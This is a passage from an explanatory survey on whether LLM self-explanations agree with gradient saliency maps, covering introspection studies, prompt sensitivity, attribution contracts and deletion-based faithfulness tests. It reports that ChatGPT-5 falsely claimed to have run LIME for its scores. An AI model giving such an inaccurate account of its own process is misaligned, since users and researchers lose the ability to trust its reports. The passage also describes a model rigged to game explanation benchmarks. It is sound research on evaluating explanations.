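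In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report preferences that they could not guess from common sense. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight for each attribute and showed the models only the resulting choices. In separate chats, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 without fine-tuning.

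So the reports contained information about the fine-tuned models. Plunkett and colleagues do not conclude that the models introspected, because the fine-tuning may have taught them to describe the preferences as well as act on them. The preference weights also applied to a series of choices, while a word score concerns one prediction about one text.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6%. After training on the results of removing hints, a copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B, trained to predict the same changes in Qwen's answers, reached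 58.1%. Li and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. A simpler possibility is that a copy of Qwen is better than Llama is at working out what Qwen would answer without the hint.

The sceptical view is that a model names the words that people usually name. Madsen and colleagues observe that if a model imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains, its explanations will match its classifications even if it has no self-knowledge. Brandl and Eberle found that the words named by Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral agreed fairly well with words people had highlighted in English film reviews, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.53 and 0.60 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models' words had slight agreement at best with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through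 the model's layers.

The wording of the request may explain part of this. Brandl and Eberle asked for words that "show evidence for" the label, which is close to what the human annotators had to mark. A model can answer that question well without any information about its own processing. Doi and colleagues asked for the most important word "for determining the sentiment", which is also a question about the text. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 both what "you" would say and what "a human" would say, and its explanations passed their tests about equally often. This would be expected if the model answered both from general knowledge, although similar pass rates don't show that it named the same words.

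The two views predict different reports only when a model relies on something that people would not mention, such as a planted hint or a random preference. The untrained Qwen3-8B did badly at reporting planted hints, and GPT-4o did moderately well at reporting random preferences. Besides using different models, the first experiment concerned a single answer and the second a lasting tendency. Neither justifies a general conclusion about self-explanations.

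### Unusable and unstable replies

A gradient calculation returns a number for every token, but a prompted model's reply can fail to answer the request. For example, it may include a word that is not in the text and so cannot be masked. Plunkett and colleagues dropped replies that left out attributes or invented new ones. Madsen and colleagues discarded refusals and removed commentary that models added despite instructions not to explain.

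Prompted models can also select too many words. When Brandl and Eberle set no limit, the models returned 80% of the tokens in film reviews, while people had marked about 30%. The researchers then set a maximum for each review, based on how much people had marked, but Mistral exceeded it in about a third of its replies. They also asked for replies in JSON, a standard data format, but Llama 2 made syntax errors in 86% of its replies, compared with 2% for Llama 3 and 5% for Mistral. They used Llama 3 to correct the syntax, which saved the data but meant that a second model could have altered the explanations.

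Models follow instructions for some forms of explanation much less often than for others. Doi and colleagues asked Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, to explain its labels for about 5,000 social media posts by listing, redacting or editing exactly one word. It followed the instructions in 4,600 of the lists, but in only 886 of the redactions and 529 of the edits. Redaction was therefore harder than listing, at least with a limit of one word, although Madsen and colleagues had suggested it might be easier because models probably have built-in mechanisms for copying text. Doi and colleagues excluded the failures, reasoning that they show poor instruction-following, not unfaithfulness. Their results for edits by the untrained model therefore describe only about a tenth of its replies, which may not be typical.

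Explanations in the right format can still change with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with ten worked examples. They used Kendall's tau to compare how a model ranked the fields of the records under each pair of prompts. Tau is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The averages were 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The temperature was zero, so random sampling is an unlikely cause of the differences. Some of them may be genuine, because a new prompt can change how the model reaches its decision. The worked examples also included explanations, which could have taught the model what kind of answer to give. Madsen and colleagues used no examples, because nobody knows the true explanations they would need to include.

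Teofili and colleagues also asked for scores both for whole fields, such as a camera's model name, and for the individual words in them. They averaged the word scores within each field and compared the resulting ranking with the direct field scores. The average tau was between 0.02 and 0.09 for every model and prompt. Averaging the word scores may partly explain the low agreement, because it lowers the score of a long field with one decisive word. Even so, agreement this close to zero makes it hard to believe that both sets of scores measure how much each field contributed to the decision.

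## Do the two kinds of explanation answer the same question?

A heat map and a chatbot's word list may disagree about the same review because one of them is wrong or because they explain different things. In the second case, the disagreement is not evidence against either. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases by using an attribution contract, a statement of what a set of word scores explains. It has five elements: the score, what is held fixed, the output, the generation process and the features that may receive credit.

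### The five elements

In Nguyen's example, a user asks a model to translate "The dog is black" into French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". A researcher wants to explain why the model wrote "noir".

The score is the number to be explained, such as the logit or log-probability of "noir". The output is the text that this number belongs to, which could be the single token "noir" or the whole sentence. The generation process is how the model gets from the prompt to the output. Here the model writes one token at a time, so "Le chien est" is already part of its input when it computes the probability of "noir". The eligible features are the inputs that can receive credit, which include the prompt and may include "Le chien est". Inputs held fixed keep their real values while the method varies the others. In Integrated Gradients, a fixed token has the same embedding in the baseline as in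 the real input, so its attribution is zero.

If every token can receive credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make a French adjective likely. If the French words are held fixed, most of it goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, and they come from the same model, text and method.

The contract can be filled in for the two kinds of gradient map, but a chatbot's word list leaves most of it blank.

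| Element | BERT saliency | Gradient map of a generated answer | Chatbot's word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Logit or loss of "negative" | Log-probability of "noir" | Not stated |
| Held fixed | Nothing | Nothing, or "Le chien est" | Not stated |
| Output | The label "negative" | "noir", or the whole sentence | Usually the label |
| Generation process | One pass from review to label | One token at a time | One token at a time, with the list before or after the label |
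| Eligible features | All input tokens | The prompt, with or without "Le chien est" | Usually the words of the review |

Even the BERT column requires choosing which quantity to explain. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares explaining the score of the predicted class with explaining the loss for the correct label. When BERT misclassifies a review, these concern different classes. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) mixes scores within one comparison, applying its gradient methods to the logit of the next word in a story but its erasure method to the probability.

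Teofili and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B score the fields of pairs of database records, then asked the models what the scores meant. They collected 20 accounts from each model. Claude's accounts consistently described a rule of thumb in which fields that differ between the records get positive scores, fields that agree get negative ones, and general knowledge about the fields determines the size. ChatGPT-5's accounts usually claimed that it had run LIME, a method that queries a model on many altered copies of an input and fits a linear model to the results. It had not run LIME, and several of its accounts described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama's accounts changed from record to record, and the methods they described included word-embedding similarity, token overlap and setting every score to zero.

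Claude's account is the most believable of the three, but it describes a rule for scoring fields by comparing two records. Those scores depend only on the records, so they would be the same whatever had led Claude to its decision.

A user could define the score in the prompt, for example by asking how far the probability of the label would fall if each word were missing. The model's numbers would still be guesses, but they would be guesses about something a researcher could measure.

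### How much the choices matter

Nguyen tested the effect of the contract on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open generative model, by changing one element at a time. The model answered 120 questions from the public Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen explained the answer tokens with Integrated Gradients, using zero embeddings as the baseline.

When every token could receive credit, the words the model generated received 29% of it on average, measured by absolute scores. The question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that mark the parts of the chat. Much of that went to the first token in the text, which acts as an attention sink.

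Nguyen then held the generated words fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit. This also changed the order of the prompt tokens. Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.63 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and the two top fives had 56% of their tokens in common. The order can change because the generated words now keep their real embeddings along the whole path, so the model computes the prompt's gradients from different inputs.

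The choice of score mattered about as much. Nguyen explained the same token's logit, log-probability and probability, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because the plain gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by a common factor, so they rank the tokens identically. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path along which that factor changes, so its two rankings can differ.

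The "not good" classifier shows the effect on a small scale. These are the Integrated Gradients scores for three ways of measuring its support for "negative", with the empty input as the baseline:

| Score explained | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "negative" minus logit of "positive" | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of "negative" | −0.035 | 0.416 |
| Log-probability of "negative" | −0.146 | 0.712 |

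In the first half of the path, "good" counts against "negative", and in the second half it counts in favour of it. The two halves cancel for the difference in logits. The probability and the log-probability respond less towards the end of the path, so the second half contributes less and "good" gets a negative score.

Nguyen also varied what is held fixed inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. As Integrated Gradients moves along its path, the router may send a token to different blocks, which makes the output jump, and gradients don't capture jumps. For example, a function that equals 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it has a gradient of zero on both sides of the step, so Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 0 even though the output changes by 1.

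On 60 questions, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in the logit by a median of 121% of that change with 50 points on the path, and 47% with 200. When Nguyen froze the router's choices, the median gap fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. But scores that fail this check can still rank tokens usefully. For 91% of the answer tokens, deleting prompt and answer tokens in the order of their scores did more damage than deleting them in random order.

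All these experiments use Integrated Gradients and short answers, so the exact percentages may not hold for other methods or longer texts. But the experiments show that the label "Integrated Gradients" alone does not fully describe a saliency map.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) go slightly too far when they conclude from such differences, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a disagreement between two scoring methods is informative about the model only as far as the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering the input and a definition of an absent feature. For the difference in logits in the "not good" example, gradient times input gives "good" a score of 2 and Integrated Gradients gives it 0. The scores differ only because the model multiplies the words together, and the two methods would agree on a linear model with an empty baseline. Their disagreement therefore reveals something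 about the model, although it doesn't settle how important "good" is.

Their protocol for investigating disagreements is more useful. It first checks that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, such as words or tokens. A chatbot's list of important words fails this check because nobody knows which number it explains.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Readers may mistake the 29% of credit that went to words the model generated for evidence about the prompt, an error Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

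Suppose a model's summary of a document contains a false claim, and a saliency map for the false word gives most of the credit to the words just before it in the summary and little to the document. The map shows only which tokens helped predict the false word, and recent words nearly always help, so the document may still have led to the error. To find out which part of the document did, a developer should hold the summary's earlier words fixed and give credit only to the document. The choice of map affects the repair, because the first map points to how the model generates text and the second to a passage in the source.

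The same mistake can make a gradient map seem to contradict a self-explanation. A chatbot might write "The writer hates the movie, so the review is negative" and then name "hate" as the most important word in the review. A gradient map for "negative" might assign most of the importance to "hates" in the chatbot's own sentence. The two explanations look different, although the model presumably wrote "hates" because the review contains "hate".

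Holding the chatbot's sentence fixed only partly solves this. "Hate" then gets credit for its direct effect on "negative", but none for its effect through "hates". Nguyen acknowledges in a footnote that these scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the words already written, not to everything that shaped the token. The advice about the false summary has the same problem, because a misleading passage may have influenced the token by shaping the earlier words.

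A broader contract explains the whole generated text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, given the prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This includes the effect of "hate" on "hates" and the prompt's effect on "The writer", which has nothing to do with the label. None of these problems arises if the model's answer begins with the label, because no generated words come before it. This is a good reason to ask for only the label when comparing the two kinds of explanation.

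### Two models, or one model with two prompts

Each explanation describes one model. If the saliency heat map comes from BERT and the list of important words comes from prompting GPT-4, the two may differ only because the models differ.

Explanations can differ even between copies of the same encoder. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts and changed only the random seed. The 100 most accurate copies scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A user would have no reason to prefer one copy to another, yet their explanations of the same text can differ considerably. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) also found that two models with identical predictions but different random initial parameters ranked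 the words differently.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) showed in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* that the size of the effect depends on the task. They trained copies of the encoder RoBERTa to separate ten-word sentences containing "John" from similar ones containing "James", then compared the copies' scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. Because this method is deterministic, any difference came from training. The scores agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", only the absence of "John" marked the second class, and the average correlation with the mean explanation for sentences in that class was about 0.7.

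Word scores and lists of words picked out of the text can only cover words that are there. A chatbot's free-form explanation could also cover what is missing, for example that the sentence doesn't mention John.

Anyone who compares BERT's explanations with a chatbot's should therefore first compare explanations from different copies of BERT. If these differ for the same review, a difference between the chatbot's explanation and one copy's means little. Some researchers avoid this problem by taking both kinds of explanation from the same open model.

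Using the same model is not enough if the prompts differ. For a prompt $q$ and a review $x$, the quantity to explain is

$$f_q(x) = P(\text{negative} \mid q, x)$$

Changing $q$ gives a different function of the review, even though the weights are the same. Suppose deleting "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.4 under a prompt that asks only for the label. Under a prompt that also asks for word scores, the same deletion might lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.6. "Hate" then has an occlusion score of 0.5 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second.

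Huang and colleagues therefore treat a model given two different prompts as two models. When they compared ChatGPT's scores with occlusion, they used the full explanation prompt for occlusion too and ignored the explanations it produced. They could not do this for lists of top words, because asking for a list is itself a new prompt, so they treated the lists as if an outside explainer had written them. In one of their examples, changing the prompt reversed the sign of a word's score. For a review that praises a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it wrote the scores before the label and 0.8 when it wrote them after.

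Other evidence suggests that the effect of prompts is general. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that the template around a question typically influences the logits more than the question does. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured how changes to the template alter the interactions between input tokens inside a model. Nine of ten ordinary models reacted more to added tokens than to altered ones, while five of six mixture-of-experts models showed the opposite. A request for an explanation adds tokens to the prompt, and according to work cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues, even the sentence "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate.

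### Tokens, words and paraphrases

Gradient methods score every token in the input, including some that users never see. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), an extended version of their study, covers four open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. The highest scores often went to structural tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text. High scores also went to "Reuters", "CNN" and "By" in news articles about forced labour, while the models' own explanations used words such as "trafficking", "labour" and "conditions". Part of this contrast arises because the models were told to pick out evidence from the article, so they could not have answered with a formatting token even if it had strongly affected the label.

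Researchers can drop the formatting tokens, but they still have to combine the scores for pieces of a word into one score for the whole word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the scores, *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses absolute scores so that positive and negative scores don't cancel.

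The rule matters most when the pieces have opposite effects. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found that Integrated Gradients gave high scores to negative prefixes and suffixes that reverse a word's sentiment. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un", which scores 0.6 towards "negative", and "happy", which scores −0.5. The review also contains "late", a single token that scores 0.4.

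| Rule for combining pieces | "unhappy" | Ranked above "late"? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | No |
| Average | 0.05 | No |
| Highest score | 0.6 | Yes |
| Sum of absolute scores | 1.1 | Yes |

A chatbot that names "unhappy" as the top word agrees with two of these rules and disagrees with the other two.

The mismatch is larger when a chatbot uses its own words. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested 13 prompts that asked for exactly three ranked features, and 12 of them let the chatbot name the features in its own words. If a chatbot explains its label by "lukewarm praise for the plot", the matching text in the review could be "interesting" alone, "the plot is interesting" or the whole clause beginning with "though". Whoever chooses between them adds a judgement that is in neither explanation.

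### Numbers, lists and sampled replies

A gradient calculation produces numbers with many decimal places. When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for scores to three places, it mostly wrote round ones such as 0.5 and 0.75. The reviews averaged 18.2 words, but the scores within a review took an average of only 2.72 different values when ChatGPT explained before giving its answer, and 5.69 when it explained after.

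Showing ChatGPT examples with more precise scores made its own scores less round but not more informative. In one reply, it gave "great" 0.825, the same score the word had in an example. It also gave 0.033, the example's score for "the", to 15 of the 25 words and punctuation marks, including "top" and "reached".

Coarse scores lead to ties, and tied words can't be ranked. When ChatGPT explained the soldier review before labeling it, it gave "wonderful" a score of 1 and five other words 0.5. The top three could therefore be "wonderful" plus any two of those five, which makes ten possible sets. Two sets from the same explanation may share only "wonderful". Huang and colleagues broke ties at random.

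The model's reply is also random. For fixed weights and input, a gradient is the same every time, apart from tiny rounding effects, but a chatbot's list is a sample from many possible lists. Suppose that, out of ten replies, all ten name "hate", six name "interesting" and four name "though". A researcher could turn these counts into scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which look like a heat map. But the scores measure how often the model names a word, and it can name a word in every reply even if that word has no effect on its label.

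Random variation from sampling can be reduced. *Necessary or Sufficient?* compared prompts by how many positions in the three-item ranking changed when the same request was repeated. Teofili and colleagues' results varied by less than 5% over five runs at a temperature of zero.

### Reducing both to a set of words

The usual solution is to discard everything that the two formats don't share. The researcher picks the $k$ highest-scoring words from the heat map, asks the chatbot for $k$ words and counts how many are in both sets $A$ and $B$:

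$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

Suppose the heat map for the review "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" gives "hate" 0.6, "though" 0.1 and "interesting" −0.45, where positive scores support "negative". The chatbot names "interesting" and "hate". The agreement is 50% if the researcher takes the two highest scores ("hate" and "though"), but 100% if the researcher takes the two largest regardless of sign ("hate" and "interesting"). A chatbot's answer about which words "mattered" may reflect either criterion.

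The value of $k$ also affects measured agreement. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that a low $k$ leaves out important words, while a high one adds unimportant words and inflates agreement. Two random sets of $k$ words from a text of $n$ words share $k/n$ of their words on average. For this nine-word review, that is 22% with two words and 67% with six, so agreement of 70% would be well above chance only with the shorter list.

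*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, adapts $k$ to each text. In the later version, the method keeps a word if its score is above the average for the text and higher than its neighbours' scores, so a cluster of high-scoring words counts once. A chatbot's list has no scores, so the prompt has to set its length.

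The reduction keeps only whether each word belongs to the top group. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes three stricter measures, which also require the words to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. An unranked list without signs can't be scored on any of them. The reduction also discards the sizes of the scores. A heat map that scores three words 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives the same top three as one that scores them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, although the first prediction depends almost entirely on one word.

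The reduction may still be enough in practice. The practitioners consulted for *The Disagreement Problem* said that different top features are a key sign that two explanations disagree. A developer checking for a planted trigger word, or checking whether a classifier relies on "Reuters", mainly needs to know whether the word is on the list. Sets of words are also enough for deletion tests and for comparison with human highlights. Brandl and Eberle chose extractive explanations because these allow such controlled measurements. Huang and colleagues suggest that coarse explanations may be easier to understand than precise scores, though they didn't test this on people.

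This argument is convincing for finding suspicious words if both explanations concern the same model, prompt and output. Reducing the explanations to sets of words does not correct a mismatch in any of these. The argument is weaker when the direction or size of an effect matters, as it would for someone trying to correct the gender bias in BERT's choice of "nurse" for the hospital sentence.

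## How can deleting words test both?

If the words named in an explanation led a model to its answer, deleting them should change the answer. This test needs only a text and the model's output, so it works for both a heat map and a chatbot's list. A researcher deletes from the review either the words the chatbot listed or the top $k$ words in the heat map, then runs the model again with any instructions in the prompt unchanged.

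### Measuring the change

DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of named words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(x) - P(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(x) - P(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the named words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the named words remain. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because a small drop means the named words are nearly enough by themselves.

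The "not good" classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.881 for the full phrase, 0.119 for "good" alone, and 0.5 for "not" alone or for an empty input.

| Words named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.762 | 0.381 | Positive |
| "good" | 0.381 | 0.762 | Tie |
| Both | 0.381 | 0 | Tie |

"Not" is the better one-word explanation on both measures. Naming both words gives perfect sufficiency, because nothing is missing, but only half the comprehensiveness of naming "not" alone. Removing only "not" leaves "good", which makes "positive" more likely, so the probability of "negative" falls more than it does when both words are removed.

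The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the researcher masks the named words. It needs only labels, so it works even for models that return no probabilities. But it is coarse. In a two-class task, it counts a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.99 to 0.51. It is also of little use for a model that gives nearly every text the same label, or for a chatbot whose label stays the same when a few words are masked. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes a finer variant, the fraction of words that must be removed before the label changes.

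All these results depend on how many words the researcher removes. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids choosing one number by removing the words in order of importance and averaging the drops:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[ P(x) - P(x \text{ with the top } i \text{ words removed}) \big]$$

For "not good", removing "not" first gives drops of 0.762 and 0.381, an average of 0.571. Removing "good" first gives a drop of 0.381 both times. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, rather than one word at a time, to compare short texts with long ones. A chatbot's list of words must be ranked before its AOPC can be calculated.

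The AOPC depends on how the scores rank the words, not on the sizes of the scores. Every method applied earlier to "not good" gives "not" the larger score in absolute value, so they all have an AOPC of 0.571. Deleting words can therefore reveal a bad ranking, but it can't show whether Integrated Gradients or gradient times input better measures how much "good" matters.

### Scores from different models

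An AOPC of 0.571 is the best that any explanation of "not good" can achieve, though it sounds mediocre. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the limits on AOPC depend on the model. For example, one linear model might give four words weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A perfect explanation gets 0.75 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer words.

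The same thing happens in real classifiers. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest that any word order can reach:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

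The two orders for "not good" then get scores of 1 and 0. A ten-word text has about 3.6 million orders, so for longer texts they search only the most promising orders. Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods for a single model.

A heat map of BERT and a chatbot's account of its own label explain different models, so comparing their raw scores can mislead. If the heat map scores 0.6 and the chatbot's list scores 0.3, the gap may arise because BERT relies on fewer words, not because the heat map is the better explanation. Comparing raw scores is much safer when both explanations concern the same model.

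### Text with holes in it

A review with missing words is unlike the text that the model learned from, so the model's answer may change because the review looks strange, and not because the missing words mattered. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this common objection should be more precise. For one trained model, they argue, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection is that the model never learned in training how to respond to the replacement.

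They imagine fine-tuning BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model still gives it a probability, but this depends largely on accidents such as the random seed, and so does any score that subtracts it. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so such a score misleads them.

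The method of removing words also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and measured the drop in accuracy for BERT and RoBERTa. Replacing the words with mask tokens or blocking the model's attention to them lowered accuracy comparatively little. Setting their embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10 percentage points more than mask tokens did.

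The problem is worse for models that can explain themselves. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of the generative model Gemma-2b, one they had fine-tuned for classification and one that was an ordinary instruction-tuned assistant. They counted an altered film review as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three methods of choosing the words to remove.

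| Way of removing words | Fine-tuned classifier | Instruction-tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Infilling by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

The low rates for the classifier don't show that it handles damaged text well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text. The rate for deletion also depends heavily on which explanation is used to choose the words. Deleting the words with the largest gradients made 20% of the reviews out of distribution for the assistant, compared with 81% for the words chosen by KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values. The effect of the strange text therefore doesn't cancel out when a researcher compares two explanations.

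These differences affect how explanation methods rank. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by how few words they had to replace to flip the label. For the classifier, the rankings were similar however they replaced the words. For the assistant, the rankings agreed well only when they came from three infilling models, and not when they came from mask tokens, unknown-word tokens, deletion or blocked attention.

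In infilling, which they recommend, an editor model receives the review with the top 10% of words masked, along with the label that the classifier ranked second, and fills the gaps to produce that label. If the prediction doesn't flip, the researchers mask another 10%, up to half of the text. With one editor, flipping the fine-tuned classifier's prediction took masking an average of 33.5% of the words when they were chosen by gradient norm, 40.5% by gradient times input and 44.6% at random. Integrated Gradients, approximated with only five points, did slightly worse than random at 45.7%. For the assistant, the figures ranged only from 41.4% to 44.8%, and on news topics no method consistently beat random.

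Infilling produces natural text, but a flipped label doesn't show that the model relied on the original word, because the new text may have caused the flip. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the editor could flip the label by replacing "movie" with "idea of missing this masterpiece", even if "movie" had no effect on the original prediction.

Text can also be improbable but still comprehensible. People can read a redacted document, and an assistant may be able to as well. The 93–99% figures are a good reason to distrust masking, but they don't show how often it produced a wrong verdict.

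### Redundant words and long lists

Repeated evidence is a problem for this test, as it is for occlusion. In the review where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for the label, an explanation that names only "superb" has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness.

The AOPC helps because it eventually removes both words, but a ranking can still bring them up at the wrong time. Edin and colleagues give a model that computes

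$$0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$$

With all four words present, removing $x_1$ changes nothing, and then removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 0.7. Even the best deletion order scores only 0.6. Replacing "or" with "and" makes both words in a pair necessary and raises the best score to 0.925.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) handles redundancy by recalculating word scores after each round of masking. Once "superb" is masked, occlusion shows that "wonderful" has become decisive. A researcher could likewise ask a chatbot to name another important word after each deletion, but the test would then measure a series of explanations for increasingly damaged reviews, not the one explanation that the user saw.

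The length of an explanation can matter more than its quality. An explanation that includes every word of the review always has perfect sufficiency. Comprehensiveness usually rises with length too, although "not good" is an exception. A prompted model that lists most of a review's words, as Brandl and Eberle's did when given no length limit, would therefore have a large advantage over a heat map cut off at its top few words.

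Both explanations therefore need the same number of words, and a random set of that size should serve as a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average number of tokens that people marked in each dataset, which makes the heat map comparable with human highlights. A chatbot asked for $k$ words may still return a different number. If its list is ranked, a researcher can cut it to the right length. For an unranked list, it is better to take only as many words from the heat map as the list contains, because shortening the list would require the researcher to decide which of the chatbot's words are less important.

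### Explanations made for the test

A test that deletes words tends to favor explanations that come from deleting words, and in some cases this is mathematically certain. For example, a test might check whether removing the top-ranked word flips the label of a two-class classifier. Occlusion ranks the word with the largest drop first, so if removing any single word can flip the label, removing that one will. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion is optimal on this test. It is also optimal on a test of whether higher scores go with larger drops, because occlusion scores are those drops.

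The advantage is less certain when the test removes several words together. Zhou and Shah measured AOPC versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a RoBERTa classifier on film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
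| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Occlusion roughly tied with Integrated Gradients. LIME, which tries many combinations of deletions, beat both. It also beat simple gradients on comprehensiveness in six of the seven datasets of DeYoung and colleagues. The direct search won, as expected, because it looks for the ordering of words with the best test result. Hase and colleagues got a similar result with a much simpler method. They tried random sets of words and kept the best set, and this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

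Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these measures as definitions of quality would use an explanation that doesn't optimise them. They found little sign that their search for high-scoring explanations exploited quirks of the model, and the resulting explanations did well on several other tests. This is a reasonable case for searching if the user wants to know which deletions matter, but not if the user wants to know how sensitive the model is to small changes. A gradient can measure that sensitivity correctly and still score badly on deletion tests.

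Researchers can easily overlook this bias when they propose a new method. Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA ranked first on all five of their additional deletion and insertion measures. HETA's scores already include the effect of masking each token, so part of this success is unsurprising. Comparing gradients with a chatbot's list is fairer in this respect, because neither comes from deleting words.

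A model can also be manipulated to improve its results on these tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a program that detects when words have been removed from a text and changes the model's answer to suit the test, while leaving answers to complete texts the same. In a task about the results of clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, compared with 0.15 for gradients before the manipulation. The model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. Few researchers would do this on purpose, but it shows that a model's behaviour on texts with words removed can be almost independent of its behaviour on complete texts.

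Researchers still rely on these measures. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates explanations of six LLMs with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and normalised AOPC.

### Keeping the amount of information equal

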